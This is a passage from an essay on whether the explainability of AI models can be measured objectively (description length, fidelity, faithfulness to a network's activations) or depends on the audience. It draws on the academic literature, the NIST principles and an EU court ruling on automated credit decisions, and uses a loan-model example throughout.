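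They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" if the intermediate values it implies closely match the network's own activations at every layer. This requires more than fidelity, which compares only the outputs. For example, the loan tree that checks for a guarantor and the one that checks whether the applicant is under 25 fit the verdicts on actual applicants equally well. If the black box is a network, looking inside may reveal which of the two it uses. The answer would be a fact about the network and would not depend on what the applicant knew about guarantors.

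Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument for believing in scientific theories to show that there is something real to uncover. Theories make accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. Networks also do well on new data, so their internal representations probably correspond to real structure in the world. Similarly, an explanation that accurately predicts the activations at each layer, and still holds when a researcher intervenes on them, probably matches how the network works.

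The known weakness of this argument is that false theories can also predict well. For centuries, astronomers accurately predicted the movements of the planets with a theory of epicycles that put the Earth at the centre, an example that Sarkar (2022) mentions in a different context in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a network has only one ur-explanation, whereas Méloux and colleagues found thousands of competing explanations of one tiny network. Larger networks might be different, but we can't assume that each has only one explanation.

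Even if a network has only one faithful explanation, faithfulness alone doesn't make that explanation helpful. A complete copy of the network matches its activations perfectly but is no easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want explanations that are also compressed and understandable to humans, which introduces an audience. They say the best explanation depends on the concepts and expectations the interpreter starts with, and on what she wants to do with the explanation. Someone who has to guarantee a network's performance needs more precision than someone who only wants to make crude changes to it.

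They also consider the possibility of "alien concepts", which a network uses but no human could ever understand. They hope that such concepts are rare or unimportant, but this is a conjecture for which they say they offer no arguments. If it is false, a network could have a definite ur-explanation that nobody could explain to a person.

### The politics of a fixed formula

Sarkar accepts that an explanation with a mathematical definition can have the same content for every observer, but calls this "a relatively weak form of objectivity". By that standard, anything one person tells another is objective, because the words are the same whoever hears them. Sarkar argues that people give every explanation with some outcome in mind, and that choosing the mathematical definition is itself a political decision.

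Making the comparison with words means accepting that the content doesn't change with the receiver, which is all that independence from the audience requires. Sarkar mainly objects to the assumption that an unchanging explanation must be neutral. For example, the two loan trees have equal scores, but a lender that publishes the tree about guarantors and doesn't disclose the one that favours the young has influenced what applicants will believe, which the score doesn't measure.

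Measures that include an audience don't avoid the problem, however, because someone still has to choose the readers, write the quiz and set the pass mark. A lender could test its explanation only on applicants with degrees, or ask only questions that make the policy look fair.

Sarkar also argues that people can take in only a limited amount of information, so explanations have to leave out more as models grow. This is true of explanations of everything that happens inside a model, but not necessarily of explanations of its behaviour, since a very large network can compute a simple rule.

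In *Social Construction of XAI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2022) argue that a single definition of XAI is neither feasible nor desirable at this stage. They start from a sociological theory that different social groups interpret the same technology differently until one interpretation becomes standard. They argue that imposing a definition too early could stifle innovation and lead to premature conclusions, and they think the field can make progress without waiting for agreement.

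Nyrup and Robinson worry that without a shared definition, engineers, doctors and regulators may misunderstand one another. They propose a single definition that leaves the audience and purpose open for each group to specify.

Neither concern shows whether a bit count is a good measure of anything. Researchers can define explainability in different ways and still agree on how to calculate the length of a tree, as long as none of them insists that this length is what the others mean by the word.

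### Two official texts

Officials have had to decide what to require while the argument continues. In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Under the first principle, "explanation", a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. Under "meaningful", the intended recipients should be able to understand them. "Explanation accuracy" requires the reasons to correctly reflect how the system produced its output. "Knowledge limits" requires the system to operate only under the conditions its designers intended and when it is confident enough in its output.

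NIST treats being understandable to people and being true of the system as separate requirements, and an explanation can meet either without the other. A complete list of a network's weights is accurate, but a loan applicant couldn't understand it. The applicant could easily understand "We refused you because you missed a payment", but that explanation is false if the model didn't use the missed payment.

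Fidelity and the residual belong under accuracy, although they compare only outputs and NIST also considers the system's process. Description length doesn't clearly belong under any of NIST's four principles. The audience can still affect how much accuracy is enough, because NIST accepts that a simple explanation may leave out details that only experts would find meaningful.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found the customer's creditworthiness insufficient. EU data protection law lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the EU Court of Justice had to decide what this particular customer was entitled to (C-203/22).

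The court ruled in February 2025 that the customer has to be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how the company used them. Handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or describing every step in detail would not be enough, because neither would be sufficiently concise and intelligible. The court suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

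An exact formula leaves no residual and may be the shortest complete description of the system, so it could get the best possible two-part score and still fail the court's test. The lender's exact tree would probably fail as well if the lender just printed all 191 questions.

Parts of the court's test can be checked without a reader. An expert can check whether the explanation describes the procedure that the company actually applied, and conciseness is at least partly a matter of length. But intelligibility depends on the reader, and so does the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their point of view and challenge the decision. The single sentence "We would have approved you if you had had a guarantor" serves that purpose, and the lender can test that claim on the black box.

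Under the judgment, a company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides. Secrecy is one of Nyrup and Robinson's five obstacles, so by their definition a model can become less explainable to a customer when the company's lawyers object to disclosure, even though the model has not changed. An engineer comparing two models would not want this to affect the result.

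A ruling on a right to information naturally depends on what the person with that right can understand. It does not establish what explainability is, or give engineers a reason to stop measuring explanations in bits.

### A disagreement about facts or about a word

Suppose both camps had every measurement of the loan model, including the length and fidelity of every surrogate and how well each applicant and loan officer predicts the verdicts after reading the five-question tree. One camp might call the model explainable because such a short tree matches most of its verdicts. The other might call it explainable to the officers but not to some of the applicants. Both would still expect the same result from every further test, so they would be disagreeing about what "explainable" means.

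The everyday use of "explains" makes it easy to confuse explanations that need an audience with those that don't. Nyrup and Robinson note that the verb can take three kinds of subject. A cold explains a sore throat, germ theory explains infections, and a doctor explains how a vaccine works, but only the doctor needs a listener. Someone who says that a decision tree explains a black-box model may mean that it captures a pattern in the model's outputs, as a theory does, or that it makes things clear to somebody, as a doctor does.

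Hardly anyone seems to deny that both properties exist. Hempel accepted that people explain things to particular listeners. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include the audience in their definition but propose to measure complexity without it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe there are facts about networks but say that the best explanation depends on the interpreter. Gauderis and colleagues put an objective cost and a subjective one into the same formula.

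Nyrup and Robinson use the word "tall" to show that a term can depend on context and still be objective, since 180 centimetres is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player. The analogy may fit this reading better than they intended, because the height is the same in both cases. "Explainable" could work the same way, with a quantity in bits that stays the same across audiences and a threshold that depends on the audience.

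The analogy with height fails in one respect, and this is the strongest point for the relative view. Height in centimetres is enough to decide whether someone is tall once we know the comparison group, but the number of bits is not enough to decide whether a model is explainable, even when we know the audience. The coma model's explainability changes with the purpose while its length stays the same, and two traffic rules of equal length can differ in whether anyone can make sense of them. The number of bits is therefore at most one of the things that explainability to a person depends on.

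Some disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on definitions. Researchers would still need experiments to find out whether shorter explanations help a given group of readers, and whether networks contain a single explanation that could be uncovered. What a refused applicant should be able to do with an explanation is a question of ethics and law, which no measurement can answer.

When a lender advertises its model as "explainable," most people will take this as a promise that someone can make its decisions clear to them, which is roughly what the dictionary definition suggests. A figure of 34 bits doesn't support that promise without evidence about readers. The lender could avoid this objection by calling the figure the description length of its surrogate, although Sarkar could still ask who chose the code.
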